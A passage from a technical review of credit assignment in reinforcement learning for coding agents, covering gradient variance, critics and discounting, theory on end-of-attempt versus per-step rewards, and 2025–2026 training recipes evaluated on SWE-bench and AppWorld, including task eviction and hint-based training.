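More detailed results need stronger assumptions. *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026), for instance, assumes that the gradients of different tokens in a sequence are nearly orthogonal to show that its variance has a minimum. Tokens that exercise the same habit violate this assumption. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) warns that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. That can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. The paper also warns that an action has a very large score if the policy gives it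 a very low probability. This does apply to coding agents, where one odd command can dominate an update.

The T in these formulas is the number of steps the agent actually takes. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) distinguishes it from the minimum number of steps needed to succeed, and notes that failed or unproductive actions can make T much larger. An agent that takes 120 steps to fix a bug that could be fixed in 20 therefore adds noise for all 120. The paper proposes using evolution strategies to avoid the sum over steps. These make one random change to the weights, run a complete attempt, and favor changes that led to high rewards, so there is one random change per attempt regardless of the attempt's length. But the paper doesn't claim that the total variance is independent of length, because rewards can become rarer or less informative as attempts get longer.

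A better baseline also reduces the noise. Group-relative methods use the average reward, and *The Optimal Token Baseline* reports that the remaining variance can still make the gradient suddenly grow, after which training collapses. At the level of whole attempts, the baseline that minimizes variance weights each reward by the squared norm of the attempt's summed score (the gradient of its log-probability). If this squared norm is proportional to the number of steps, long attempts count more. Suppose half of a group's attempts take 20 steps and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half take 120 steps and succeed 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, but the best baseline is (20 × 0.8 + 120 × 0.2)/140, or about 0.29. This baseline still gives every action in an attempt the same advantage.

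### Discounting and critics

A developer can reduce the noise by *discounting*, which multiplies the reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step between an action and the result. An action k steps before the end then gets γ<sup>k</sup>R. In the toy case with separate parameters and γ = 0.95 per choice, the total noise never exceeds that of about ten undiscounted choices, however many choices there are. But the signal from the pivotal choice shrinks by the same factor, and it almost disappears if that choice came early. Discounting therefore relies on the actions that matter being close to the end. In the duration bug example, the diagnosis came by step 5, but the verdict came after step 20.

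The fading is much more severe when it applies to each token. A factor of 0.95 halves the credit every 13.5 tokens and leaves 0.95<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>, of it 1,000 tokens back. At 2,000 tokens per step, almost no credit reaches even the previous step. The factor would have to be 0.999995 to leave half the credit at the start of a 131,000-token attempt. Some newer methods adapt the decay to the length of the attempt.

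A critic offers a way to keep distant credit, because an action can get credit as soon as the critic's prediction of the final reward rises. The standard formula, *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), mixes these changes in prediction with the real result. Without intermediate rewards or discounting, it is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$$

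where V is the critic's prediction and the reward R takes the place of V(h<sub>T+1</sub>) at the end. With λ = 1, the sum reduces to R − V(h<sub>t</sub>), the real result minus the prediction. With λ = 0, only the immediate change in the prediction counts.

In the toy case, the benefit of a critic depends heavily on λ. Suppose the pivotal choice comes first and a perfect critic predicts 0.5 before it and 0.75 or 0.25 after it. With λ = 1, it takes 3T attempts for the signal to equal the noise, instead of 4T − 1. That is only about a quarter fewer, because luck in the final result still affects the credit for every step. With λ = 0, an irrelevant choice gets no credit because it doesn't change the critic's prediction. Luck in the result affects only the last choice's credit, so three attempts are enough, however long each one is. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the critic's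 predictions instead of the result, but a perfect critic would already have solved the credit assignment problem.

An imperfect critic's failures can get worse as attempts get longer. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examined this in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers had adopted λ = 0.95 from work on simulated robots and Atari games, and used it both to compute advantages and to train the critic. With this setting, the final reward has a weight of 0.95<sup>k</sup> in the critic's training target for a token k places earlier, so the target for early tokens consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions. The paper's remedy is to train the critic with λ = 1, so that it learns from the actual result at every token, and to keep 0.95 only for the policy's advantages.

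*VAPO* (2025) adopts separate calculations for the critic and the policy. It also trains the critic before reinforcement learning begins, until its predictions are reasonably accurate. Developers often start a critic from a reward model, which has a different purpose, and *VAPO* attributes plain PPO's shorter outputs and lower performance to this practice.

With a λ of 0.95 for the policy, an action can still get credit for a distant reward, because the final reward no longer has to be passed back through all the tokens. If a good action raises the critic's prediction at once, it gets credit at once. But the prediction has to change within a few dozen tokens. In a coding attempt, the effects of an edit may first show up in a test run many steps later. If the critic's prediction doesn't drop when a bad edit is made, the penalty will go to the tokens just before the test run instead.

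### Evidence from simulated robots

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning trains a critic on its own next prediction. This is particularly risky in long tasks, because if each prediction is slightly wrong in the same direction, the errors add up along the chain. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated robots that learned from fixed collections of recorded behavior. The hardest tasks included rearranging eight cubes, solving a puzzle of linked light switches, and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. The researchers removed complications such as camera images and recorded up to a billion actions per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

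None of four standard methods (three reinforcement learning, one imitation) solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. More data often stopped helping well below full success, and a network 35 times as large, with 591 million parameters, wasn't enough either. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, so the data was probably adequate.

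Park and colleagues built a combination-lock task with between 256 and 4,096 positions to isolate the effect of length. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered all positions evenly, so the agent didn't have to find the right sequence by luck. One version of the learner updated each prediction from the next one. The other added up 64 actual rewards before it relied on a prediction, which shortened the longest chain of predictions from 4,096 to 64.

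The single-step learner's success fell faster as the lock got longer. Its predictions were also much further from the true values, and this error grew with distance from the end. Yet the two learners had similar TD errors, the mismatch between neighboring predictions that this kind of training minimizes, so a developer who watched only TD error would have missed the problem. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

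The same change improved results on many of the robot tasks, with an identical network. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that pursues them helped on other tasks, including the one with eight cubes. Only SHARSA, a method that shortens both the chain of predictions and the span each policy has to cover, made real progress on all four tasks. It still didn't reach 100% on all of them, and its two levels reduce the accumulation of errors but don't eliminate it. Methods that add up many actual rewards also assume that the recorded behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches.

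These results apply to coding agents only if their training uses a critic that learns from its own predictions. GRPO has no critic, so this bias can't accumulate, although GRPO is subject to the full noise of the final reward. A critic trained with λ = 1 also avoids this accumulation. The robot experiments used small networks and fixed data, so they don't show how a large pretrained critic would behave over thousands of steps. But they make it doubtful that more data and a larger model alone will fix a critic whose errors accumulate.

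### Is a reward at the end provably worse?

The results so far concern particular training methods. Separate theoretical work covers how much data the best possible method would need if it received only the total reward for each attempt, compared with a method that received a reward for every step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed collection of attempts. Their method fits a reward to every step so that the fitted rewards of each attempt add up to its observed total. It then fills these in as if someone had measured them, and passes the data to any ordinary algorithm. The main theorem bounds how far the fitted rewards can misjudge the value of a policy. For a given accuracy ε, it is enough to have a number of attempts on the order of

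$$\frac{T^3\,C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures how well the data cover the policy: it is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some state more often than the data do. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the attempts are independent. It also requires each state to contain everything relevant to what happens next.

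The fitted reward could be too high at one step and too low at another, and the errors could cancel to give the right total. Shared states limit this cancellation. If many attempts reach the same state by different routes, what happens afterward can't depend on the route. An error before that state therefore can't reliably cancel one after it, and a large error on either side would show up as variation in the totals.

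Jia and colleagues conclude that rewards at the end are no harder to learn from than rewards at every step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, T, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Those factors can still be very large. The guarantee includes a T³ term, which grows a millionfold when T rises from 50 to 5,000. This is only an upper limit, though, and the actual difficulty may be far lower.

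The assumption about states also fits coding agents poorly. The policy acts on the entire history, so two attempts share a state only until they first differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model's state is its full text, C essentially becomes the ratio between a complete attempt's probabilities under the new and old policies. This ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in some attempt, the ratio is about 14,000 after 100 steps and above 10<sup>41</sup> after 1,000. A method that recognized equivalent situations, such as the same project files reached by different commands, might avoid this growth, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

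*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that collects new attempts as it learns. It replaces C with *coverability*, which is small if a single mixture of states and actions covers what every candidate policy might do. The number of attempts the algorithm needs is proportional to the product of coverability, T³/ε², and the complexity of the functions it may learn. A comparable algorithm with rewards at every step needs fewer attempts, but only by a factor of about T. The guarantee requires that the candidate functions include the true rewards and values (*realizability*), and that computing a value one step back from any candidate gives a function the learner can also represent (*completeness*).

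If the same action in the same state always has the same effect, as is true of most commands in a sandbox, completeness is unnecessary. A simpler algorithm then works, although the bound it guarantees grows with T⁴.

Exploration also makes it risky to fit the step rewards first and choose actions afterward. In a two-step example from Chen and colleagues, the first step truly earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A wrong model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. Both models predict a total of 0.39 when the agent chooses B. If the learner settles on the wrong model, it keeps choosing B and never collects the evidence that would correct it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together, favoring optimistic estimates.

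Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from a single reward at the end can take exponentially more attempts than learning from rewards at every step, even when there are only two steps. In their example, the learner picks one of many directions in a d-dimensional space and tries to match a hidden direction. Let x be the similarity between the two. The expected reward is (1 + x)/3 for the first step, plus a small bonus if the match is exact, and (1 − x)/3 for the second. With rewards at every step, the learner can use them to estimate how close each guess was, and the number of attempts needed grows only with d². With only the total reward, x cancels out, so every wrong guess has the same expected reward of 2/3 and only the exact match has more. The learner then has to try the candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with d. With 100 dimensions, there can be over 600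 million.

This is consistent with the polynomial guarantee. Each candidate direction leads to its own state, so no mixture covers them all well, and the coverability is as large as the number of candidates. The general guarantee is therefore exponential in d here too. Rewards at every step avoid this exponential data requirement because they show a simple pattern across states, which is lost when the rewards are summed. The two kinds of feedback need similar amounts of data when coverability is small, but the difference can be exponential when coverability is large and learning depends on a pattern in the step rewards.

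The comparison is also of limited use for coding agents whose only goal is to pass the final tests. The theorems assume that every step has a true reward, which the learner may or may not see. For these agents, the true reward is 0 at every step but the last, so showing the learner the earlier rewards adds nothing. Developers who want rewards along the way have to construct them.

Jia and colleagues show that the best policy stays the same if each step's reward is its advantage under some fixed policy, meaning how much the action improves that policy's expected result. The expected advantages along an attempt add up to the difference between the new policy's expected result and the fixed policy's, so maximizing their sum also maximizes the new policy's expected result. Many methods instead reward a step with its Q-value, the predicted final result after that step. Adding up Q-values counts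 the same expected success again at every step, which can favor staying in promising states over reaching the best result. In one counterexample, the policy that this reward favors falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward.

### What it takes to measure a step's effect

To use advantages as rewards, a developer has to know how much a step changed the expected result. Zhang defines this effect as the average reward after the action the agent took minus the average reward after a reference action, with both starting from the same state and everything afterward handled in the same way. The effect therefore depends on the reference action. Running the tests may look valuable compared with submitting immediately, but worthless compared with running them one step later.

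Zhang's first proposition gives conditions under which a direct experiment measures this contrast without bias. The experimenter restores the exact state from before the step, executes each action, lets the same policy continue under the same rules, and averages the difference in reward. Using the same random numbers in both branches may reduce the variance of the estimate, but it doesn't change what the experiment measures.

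"Exact state" is a demanding condition because it includes files, running processes and anything else that affects the result, even if the agent never saw it. Feeding the same text back into the model does not restore the sandbox, and may not reproduce the model's internal state either. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), who found that re-feeding text in this way can add noise to estimates of credit for individual tokens. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ.

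The experiment also takes a lot of computation. If one action leads to success 75% of the time and the other 25%, the difference is twice its standard error after six pairs of continuations. For 60% against 50%, that takes about 200 pairs. A continuation runs for 2,500 steps on average, so testing every step of a 5,000-step attempt with only six pairs each would take about 150 million steps, compared with 100 million in the toy calculation for the ordinary policy gradient. Restoring the state makes the answer valid, but the method saves computation only if it tests a few well-chosen steps or reuses attempts that happen to share a state.

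The second proposition shows that, without restoration, logged data can fail to reveal even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose that a sandbox's cache is stale in half of all attempts, and that the saved log omits the message about it. The agent clears the cache when it is stale, leaves it alone when it is fresh, and always succeeds. The log shows only that half the attempts cleared the cache and that every attempt passed. In one possible world, leaving a stale cache would have caused a failure, while clearing a fresh one would have been harmless. Always clearing the cache rather than never clearing it then raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points. In another, a stale cache is harmless but clearing a fresh one breaks the build, so always clearing lowers the rate by 50 points. Both worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more of them would not distinguish the two.

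Information missing from the log can distort credit assignment only if the agent acted on it. During training, the policy's choices depend only on chance and the history it was given. If the log preserves that whole history, hidden facts about the sandbox can influence a choice only through what the agent saw, so the policy gradient remains correct on average even when the agent doesn't see the full state. The distortion can arise when someone assigns credit from a shortened log, a summary, or another system's attempts without its private reasoning. Even a complete log can't show the effect of an action that the policy never takes.

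Critics and language models that judge individual steps have the same limits. Zhang treats their scores as predictions of credit until someone checks them against real continuations. Among 42 papers on credit assignment that two researchers coded in detail, 32 proposed a mechanism to address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, 19 addressed the limits of replaying an attempt, and 10 addressed information missing from the history.

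## How far does training on the final outcome alone get?

Despite this noise, pass-or-fail training has worked well on attempts of up to about 100 steps. Golubev and colleagues gave an early demonstration in August 2025 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. It initially solved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, largely because it kept formatting its commands incorrectly. The researchers first corrected this with *rejection fine-tuning*. They had the model attempt each training task ten times, then trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed, excluding turns with malformed commands. This raised the score to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.7% with attempts of at most 40 steps, and to 39.0% after the researchers doubled that limit and the context length. The last gain may be smaller than it looks, because on two monthly sets of newer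 issues the longer attempts changed the score from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, both within the margin of error.

Much smaller models have since passed 39%. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, and 65.0% when the training tasks were also cleaned up. But Qwen3.5-4B scored 47.4% before this training, so it already beat the 72-billion-parameter agent of 2025. Reinforcement learning added 18.5 points in the older project and 14.6 in the newer one (before the cleanup), so much of the progress in final scores comes from better starting models.

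The 2025 run also had a problem that turned out to be typical. Midway through, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generates attempts, and the new version silently stopped the model from choosing unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first, then got worse after five to ten rounds of training, because the update formula assumes that attempts are sampled from the model's full range of choices. Scores recovered once the researchers turned the filter off.

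### Larger groups and one update per batch

Pu and colleagues aim to show that the apparent limits of outcome-only training come from how people run it. They blame low signal coverage, which they fix with groups of 32 attempts, and *drift*, in which the policy narrows to a small repertoire and stops exploring because training returns to the same few tasks many times. Their recipe, CANOPY, keeps the hardest tasks in the pool and makes exactly one update from each batch of attempts, so the policy never learns from an attempt by an older version of itself. It also adds a small penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities.

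Their main test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated everyday applications, and unit tests check the final state. The training pool had only 90 tasks. Each of the 90 updates used all of them, and an attempt took 42.5 turns on average. With the 50-turn limit used in training, Qwen3-14B's score on the standard test set rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With a limit of 100 turns and nearly twice the token budget at test time, the trained model scored 83.2% and the untrained model 32.4%. On a harder set that includes applications absent from training, they scored 66.1% and 19.7%, respectively.

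These are averages over four runs. The single run that Pu and colleagues submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% and 67.6%, and ranked first in February 2026. The next-best trained model in their comparison scored 75.2% on the standard set. Some agents built on much larger closed models do better, though the best of them, at 98.2%, followed different rules.

The result also bears on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The trained model solved 86.9% of the standard tasks in one try, while the untrained model solved only 58.9% at least once in four tries. This is evidence that training added new ability, but the untrained model might solve many more tasks if given a hundred tries.

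For software repair, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks, none from a project that appears in SWE-bench Verified. Its score on that benchmark rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. They cut the group to 16 attempts because each one took more compute, strengthened the anchor, and gave a reward of −0.2 instead of 0 to attempts that produced no usable change.

Pu and colleagues repeated the AppWorld training, changing one thing at a time, to find out which parts of the setup mattered. The scores are for the standard test set at the 50-turn limit.

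| Change to the recipe | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – |
| Reward the fraction of tests passed | 77.7 | 1.8 |
| Give every attempt equal weight, whatever its length | 74.1 | 5.4 |
| Drop the hardest tasks | 73.5 | 6.0 |
| Remove the anchor | 72.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | 16.4 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 | 17.4 |

The two largest effects are the hardest to interpret. With eight attempts per task, the model trained on a quarter as many attempts overall, so the 16.4 points include the effect of having less data. Splitting each batch into two updates means the second uses slightly stale data, but it also doubles the number of updates and halves the data used for each. The policy barely changed between the two updates, so staleness may not be the cause. Each variant was trained only once. Evaluation noise alone is about half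 a point, and the variation between training runs is unknown.

### A recipe that keeps what it learns

In supervised learning, developers routinely check that a training program can memorize a small set of examples. Liu and colleagues began with the same check. They picked 160 tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts and trained on them repeatedly. There is little reason to trust a training recipe on thousands of tasks if it can't master 160 that are known to be solvable.

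Two public recipes failed this test. Both quickly reached a success rate of about 70%. The first, SkyRL, is *synchronous*: it finishes all the attempts before it changes the weights. At update 29 its success rate dropped to 36%, as the agent often stopped submitting its work, and recovered within two updates. Prime-RL is *asynchronous*, which means that the model goes on generating attempts while training changes its weights. This keeps the hardware busy, but a long attempt can span several versions of the policy and be stale by the time it counts. Prime-RL had collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. (Both recipes had to be adapted to this model, so the adaptation may share the blame.)

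Anyone who had stopped after the first few passes would have considered both recipes successful. A simple model in the paper describes what a leaky recipe does in the long run. If the policy learns unsolved tasks at rate g and loses solved ones at rate d, its success rate settles at

$$q^* = \frac{g}{g+d}$$

A policy that learns nine times as fast as it forgets never gets past 90%. This model of learning and forgetting fits a training recipe that levels off too low, but not Prime-RL's collapse, which would require the rates to change during training.

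Liu and colleagues first fixed the reward. Agent software often helps when a model writes a malformed command, such as by returning a hint and letting it continue. If the attempt later succeeds, training reinforces the malformed command along with everything else, which is a simple case of the credit assignment problem. They solved it without a new way to divide credit, by ending the attempt with a reward of 0 if the model writes a malformed command, repeats a command or fails to submit. Because every attempt with a malformed command now fails, the link between the command and the outcome is as strong as it can be.

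The success rate rose to 74.5%, then started to collapse after 42 passes, again with formatting problems. The software that reads the model's commands was repairing some of them before the check ran. In one test, a command contained two conflicting instructions, and most of the public tools ran the one that deletes a directory instead of the one that lists its files. After the check was moved to the model's raw output, training no longer collapsed, but the success rate stayed around 80%.

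The remaining repairs were to the training software. One program generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The mismatch is worse with Qwen3.5 because part of the model keeps a running state that it updates with every token, so rounding errors build up over a long attempt. Storing that state at higher precision cut the measured mismatch by more than half. The generating program also now recomputes its stored intermediate results whenever the weights change, because the old ones came from the previous policy.

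Stale attempts were partly a scheduling problem. In one full-scale run, a single copy of the model was handling 186 requests at once while others had 8. A group can't enter training until its last attempt finishes, so the slow copy delayed whole groups until they exceeded the age limit of four updates and were discarded. Sending each new group to the least busy copy reduced the losses from 27 attempts per update to fewer than one and lowered the average age from 3.1 to 2.0 updates. For the stale attempts that remain, the update weights each token by how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose it, and ignores the very few tokens that have become more than twice as likely.

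With all of this in place, the success rate on the 160 tasks reached 93.0% after 100 passes and 95.8% after 200. Repairing the machinery alone was not enough, because training still collapsed under Prime-RL's original reward rules.

Liu and colleagues then trained on 3,606 existing tasks from a public collection, R2E-Gym, without changing the issues or tests. This run raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 47.4% to 62.0%. The 62.0% is from the best of many checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark. The average between updates 300 and 500 was 58.4%, and the score was declining by the end. On SWE-bench Pro, which was not used to choose the checkpoint, the score rose by a similar amount, from 25.0% to 38.3%.

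The two successful recipes of 2026 differ on several points. Pu and colleagues lost 7 points without an anchor, while Liu and colleagues used none, even for 200 passes over the same 160 tasks. Liu and colleagues also accepted attempts up to eight updates old in the full run, and found no clear difference from a limit of four. Golubev and colleagues made between two and eight updates from each batch. So an anchor and a strict limit on the age of attempts may protect training in one set-up but be unnecessary in another. Both 2026 projects found that giving every attempt equal weight, which shrinks the influence of each token in a long attempt, lowered scores, by 5.4 points in one and 3.4 in the other.

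### Are finer methods being compared with weak baselines?

Papers on credit assignment usually compare a new method with plain GRPO and attribute the difference to finer credit. This comparison is fair only if the GRPO baseline works about as well as it can. The results above give good reason to doubt that it usually does.

Earlier reinforcement learning on AppWorld used at most eight attempts per task. In the comparison by Pu and colleagues, SALT, a method that redistributes credit among steps, scores 66.2%, and GVPO, which adds signals from the execution process, scores 72.6%. Their own recipe scores 63.1% with eight attempts and 79.5% with 32, so group size and the extra data that comes with it can account for a larger difference than the gains reported for many new methods. They gained even more by fixing silent faults in the software that ran AppWorld. Similar runs stalled at about 47%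 before the repairs and reached 73% to 74% afterward. A researcher who had added a new credit method at the same time could easily have attributed the 26-point gain to that method.

A single project's results can also overstate the benefit of a particular kind of training data. FrogNano, a project from September 2026, trained Qwen3.5-4B on automatically generated tasks of suitable difficulty and reached 61.5%, but only 48.0% to 53.4% when it trained on existing tasks with the same recipe. Liu and colleagues matched the 61.5% using existing tasks and about a sixth as many attempts. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different task collections and agent software.

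Settings can affect a model's score more than training does. Liu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3.5-9B solved 56.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while Pu and colleagues got 47.9% from the same model after training, with its thinking mode switched off and far fewer tokens allowed. Some of the 16.6-point gain that Pu and colleagues reported may therefore be ability that the model would have shown without training under better settings.

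These results leave open whether finer credit assignment helps. SALT and GVPO used an older, though larger, model, so their scores aren't directly comparable with CANOPY's. Pu and colleagues tried only one finer reward, the fraction of tests passed, which grades the final result in more detail but doesn't identify which steps produced it. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues added a step-level method to their own tuned recipe. That experiment would settle the question if it also held computation constant. Groups of 32 take four times as many attempts as groups of eight, so a method that got the same result from eight would be useful even if it never raised the final score.

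The evidence shows that a gain of five or ten points over an untuned baseline is a poor measure of credit assignment, so anyone proposing a new method now has to show that its gains come from assigning credit better.

### How far the results reach

All of these experiments used fairly short attempts. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt at 100 steps or 131,072 tokens. Pu and colleagues, who trained with limits of 50 and 80 turns, restrict their claim to tasks with tens of turns, a shell or interpreter, and an automatic check of the result. Nobody varied the length of attempts while holding difficulty constant, so the experiments don't show where outcome-only training would stop working.

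If the toy calculations in the previous section are a guide, how far outcome-only training gets depends on whether the model has to learn a habit or a one-off decision. Much of the visible improvement in these projects was in habits: writing valid commands, not repeating them, and submitting the work. Success at 100 steps is therefore weak evidence that the same reward could teach a model to make a single early design decision well in a much longer project.

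The starting model also has to succeed sometimes. Before training, the models in the two 2026 software projects solved 47.4% and 31.3% of SWE-bench Verified, and the AppWorld model solved 22.8% of the standard tasks. Within about ten updates on AppWorld's training tasks, there were no more groups in which all 32 attempts failed. Golubev and colleagues started with a weaker model, which solved 11.4%, and used imitation to nearly double that before reinforcement learning. None of these projects shows a model learning tasks it initially never solves.

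"Outcome alone" also doesn't quite describe the software runs. The AppWorld run used a pure pass-or-fail reward, but Golubev and colleagues penalized long attempts, Pu and colleagues penalized missing patches, and Liu and colleagues cut attempts off at the first malformed command. These simple rules encode human knowledge about which behavior is bad, and they can backfire. When Liu and colleagues tried a length penalty, the score peaked at 60.0% at update 250 and was down to 20.3% a hundred updates later.

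Leaving failures out of training is also risky. Some developers exclude attempts that run past the context limit because, without a verdict, they seem uninformative. Golubev and colleagues found that many of these attempts were stuck in a loop, and that a model never penalized for looping may do it more often.

### Which tasks to keep

In the first 127 updates on R2E-Gym, 35.0% of attempts were in groups where every attempt failed and 16.6% were in groups where every attempt succeeded, so more than half of the attempts were wasted.

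DAPO discards such groups after the tests have run to make room in the batch for groups that do have a signal, a step called *dynamic sampling*. The model has already made the attempts by then, so to save that computation, a developer has to predict which tasks will be uninformative. Golubev and colleagues did this once, between their two stages of reinforcement learning. They removed tasks with a success rate of two thirds and tasks the model had never solved, which helped cut the pool from 7,249 to 2,028.

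Liu and colleagues continuously remove tasks from the pool during training, which they call *eviction*. They evict a task the first time all eight attempts succeed, or after three consecutive appearances in which all eight fail. In one run, this reduced the share of attempts in uninformative groups from 49.4% during the first 100 updates to 19.6% between updates 401 and 500.

Retiring mastered tasks from training assumes that the model will still be able to solve them later. In a later run on the cleaned-up tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark score fell by 8.6 points in the 200 updates after its peak, while the training reward, which counted every retired task as solved, hardly moved. When Liu and colleagues retested 900 retired tasks, the average reward fell from about 0.95 at update 350 to 0.85 at update 500, partly because the model had begun to produce malformed output again.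 A 9-billion-parameter model trained the same way forgot almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, but they compared only these two models.

Pu and colleagues advise keeping the hardest tasks, which were worth 6 points in their experiment, but those tasks differ from the ones removed here for repeated failure. AppWorld labels its tasks by difficulty, and the model was soon solving even the hardest training tasks some of the time, so those tasks kept producing mixed groups after the easier ones had become too easy. Eviction applies to tasks that the model has just failed 24 times in a row. The pools also differ in size, and losing the hardest tier matters more with only 90 tasks than with 3,606.

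An eviction rule that is safe with large groups can still discard useful tasks that the policy rarely solves when groups are small. With groups of 8, a task that the policy solves once in twenty attempts has a 29% chance of failing all 24 attempts in its first three appearances and being evicted. With groups of 32, eviction would take 96 failures in a row, and the chance is only 0.7%. The rule can also discard a task that is too hard early in training but would have become solvable later, because evicted tasks return only if the rest of the pool runs out.

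In practice, Liu and colleagues found no measurable harm from evicting failed tasks. Average scores were 53.2% with eviction and 53.9% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. They still dropped the rule for their later runs on the cleaned-up tasks, and retired only the tasks that the model had mastered.

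## What can be learned from attempts that fail?

Suppose the policy tries to fix the duration bug eight times and fails every time. Group-relative training then leaves the policy unchanged, even though each attempt produced information. One patch may have failed a single test, with a message that the function returned −30 instead of the expected −90. The training data often also include the developers' own fix. Tasks on which every attempt fails are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a mathematics training set.

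Sampling more attempts at each task finds some rare successes, and partial credit for tests can rank the failures. The methods in this section instead give the model extra text, such as a hint, an error message or part of a solution. Some methods use the text to produce new attempts. The hidden tests still determine every reward, so a wrong hint mostly wastes computation. Other methods use the text to calculate a target for each token of an attempt the model has already made. No test checks these targets, so the model can learn mistakes from a wrong hint.

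### Starting from a partial solution

*POPE* stands for privileged on-policy exploration, where "privileged" information is available in training but not afterward. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues take a human-written solution, cut it off at several points, and keep the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. Half of the training prompts include this opening and ask the model to continue from it, while the other half present the same problems without it. The updates apply only to what the model writes, so it isn't trained to copy the human text.

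Even a weak hint can greatly increase the signal. If it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds rises from 0.8% to 57%.

Qu and colleagues explain why practice with a hint also helps a model on attempts without one. Hinted attempts teach the model to finish from a promising intermediate point, so an unhinted attempt only has to reach such a point instead of having to find the whole solution by luck. Reasoning models also tend to go back over earlier steps, so a hinted attempt often works through the hint's ideas again from near the beginning.

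The main experiment used 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, and without hints, the model solved 42.5% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The success rate per attempt differed less, at 15.5% against 13.6%. The model had trained on these problems, but scores also rose on two mathematics competitions, from 49.6% to 53.1% on AIME 2025 and from 31.0% to 37.8% on HMMT 2025. The untrained model solved 7.4% of the hard problems within 16 attempts in the same evaluation, so ordinary training had some successes to learn from.

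The model did much worse when trained to imitate the human solutions directly, solving 12.4% of problems within 16 attempts. Adding 1,000 easier problems didn't help either. After ordinary training on this mix, the model solved the hard problems in only 2.2% of attempts, because the updates favored problems that were already earning rewards. With hints, it solved them in 14.0% of attempts.

Qu and colleagues also produced a skill that depends on the hint, which was a partial solution. They changed the prompt so that the model had to use the hint without restating or revisiting it. The model then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it. A developer who measured only hinted attempts would have preferred the changed prompt and missed the decline in unhinted ones.

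*POPE* needs a correct solution whose opening is useful by itself. Mathematical solutions have such openings, but a software patch records only the result of a repair, not the search that led to it. Methods for training software agents have therefore used other kinds of help. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), which trains software agents with hints, compares its method with two versions of an earlier framework, Agent-RLVR, one that gives the agent a plan and one that gives it feedback from the environment.

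### Trying again with the test output

A failed patch can provide a hint for the next attempt. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent try again after a failure. The software first restores the project to its original state, so that leftover files and processes don't affect the result. It then starts a new attempt with a prompt that contains the issue, the failed patch and an excerpt of the test output. For the duration bug, the agent would know from the start of its second attempt that the first patch returned −30 instead of −90.

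Each update uses 16 tasks with eight first attempts at each. Each failed first attempt triggers one retry, so a task can have up to 16 attempts. Each attempt keeps the reward for its own patch, so a successful retry doesn't change the earlier failure's reward. But all the attempts at a task, including retries, form a single comparison group.

If all eight first attempts fail and one retry passes, the group has one success in 16. Under the paper's formula, the successful retry gets an advantage of +1 and each failure about −0.26. If each retry has a 5% chance of passing, 34% of groups whose first attempts all fail will have at least one successful retry to learn from. But pooling compares first attempts with retries that had more information, and earlier outcomes determine which retries exist. Liufu and colleagues acknowledge that the update therefore loses the usual guarantee of being right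 on average.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,518 tasks from R2E-Gym, once with plain GRPO and once with retries, and evaluated both models on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives averages over three evaluation runs. Its last two columns show how often a second attempt succeeded after the first failed.

| Policy | First attempt | Within two attempts, with test output | Retry with test output | Fresh retry |
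|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
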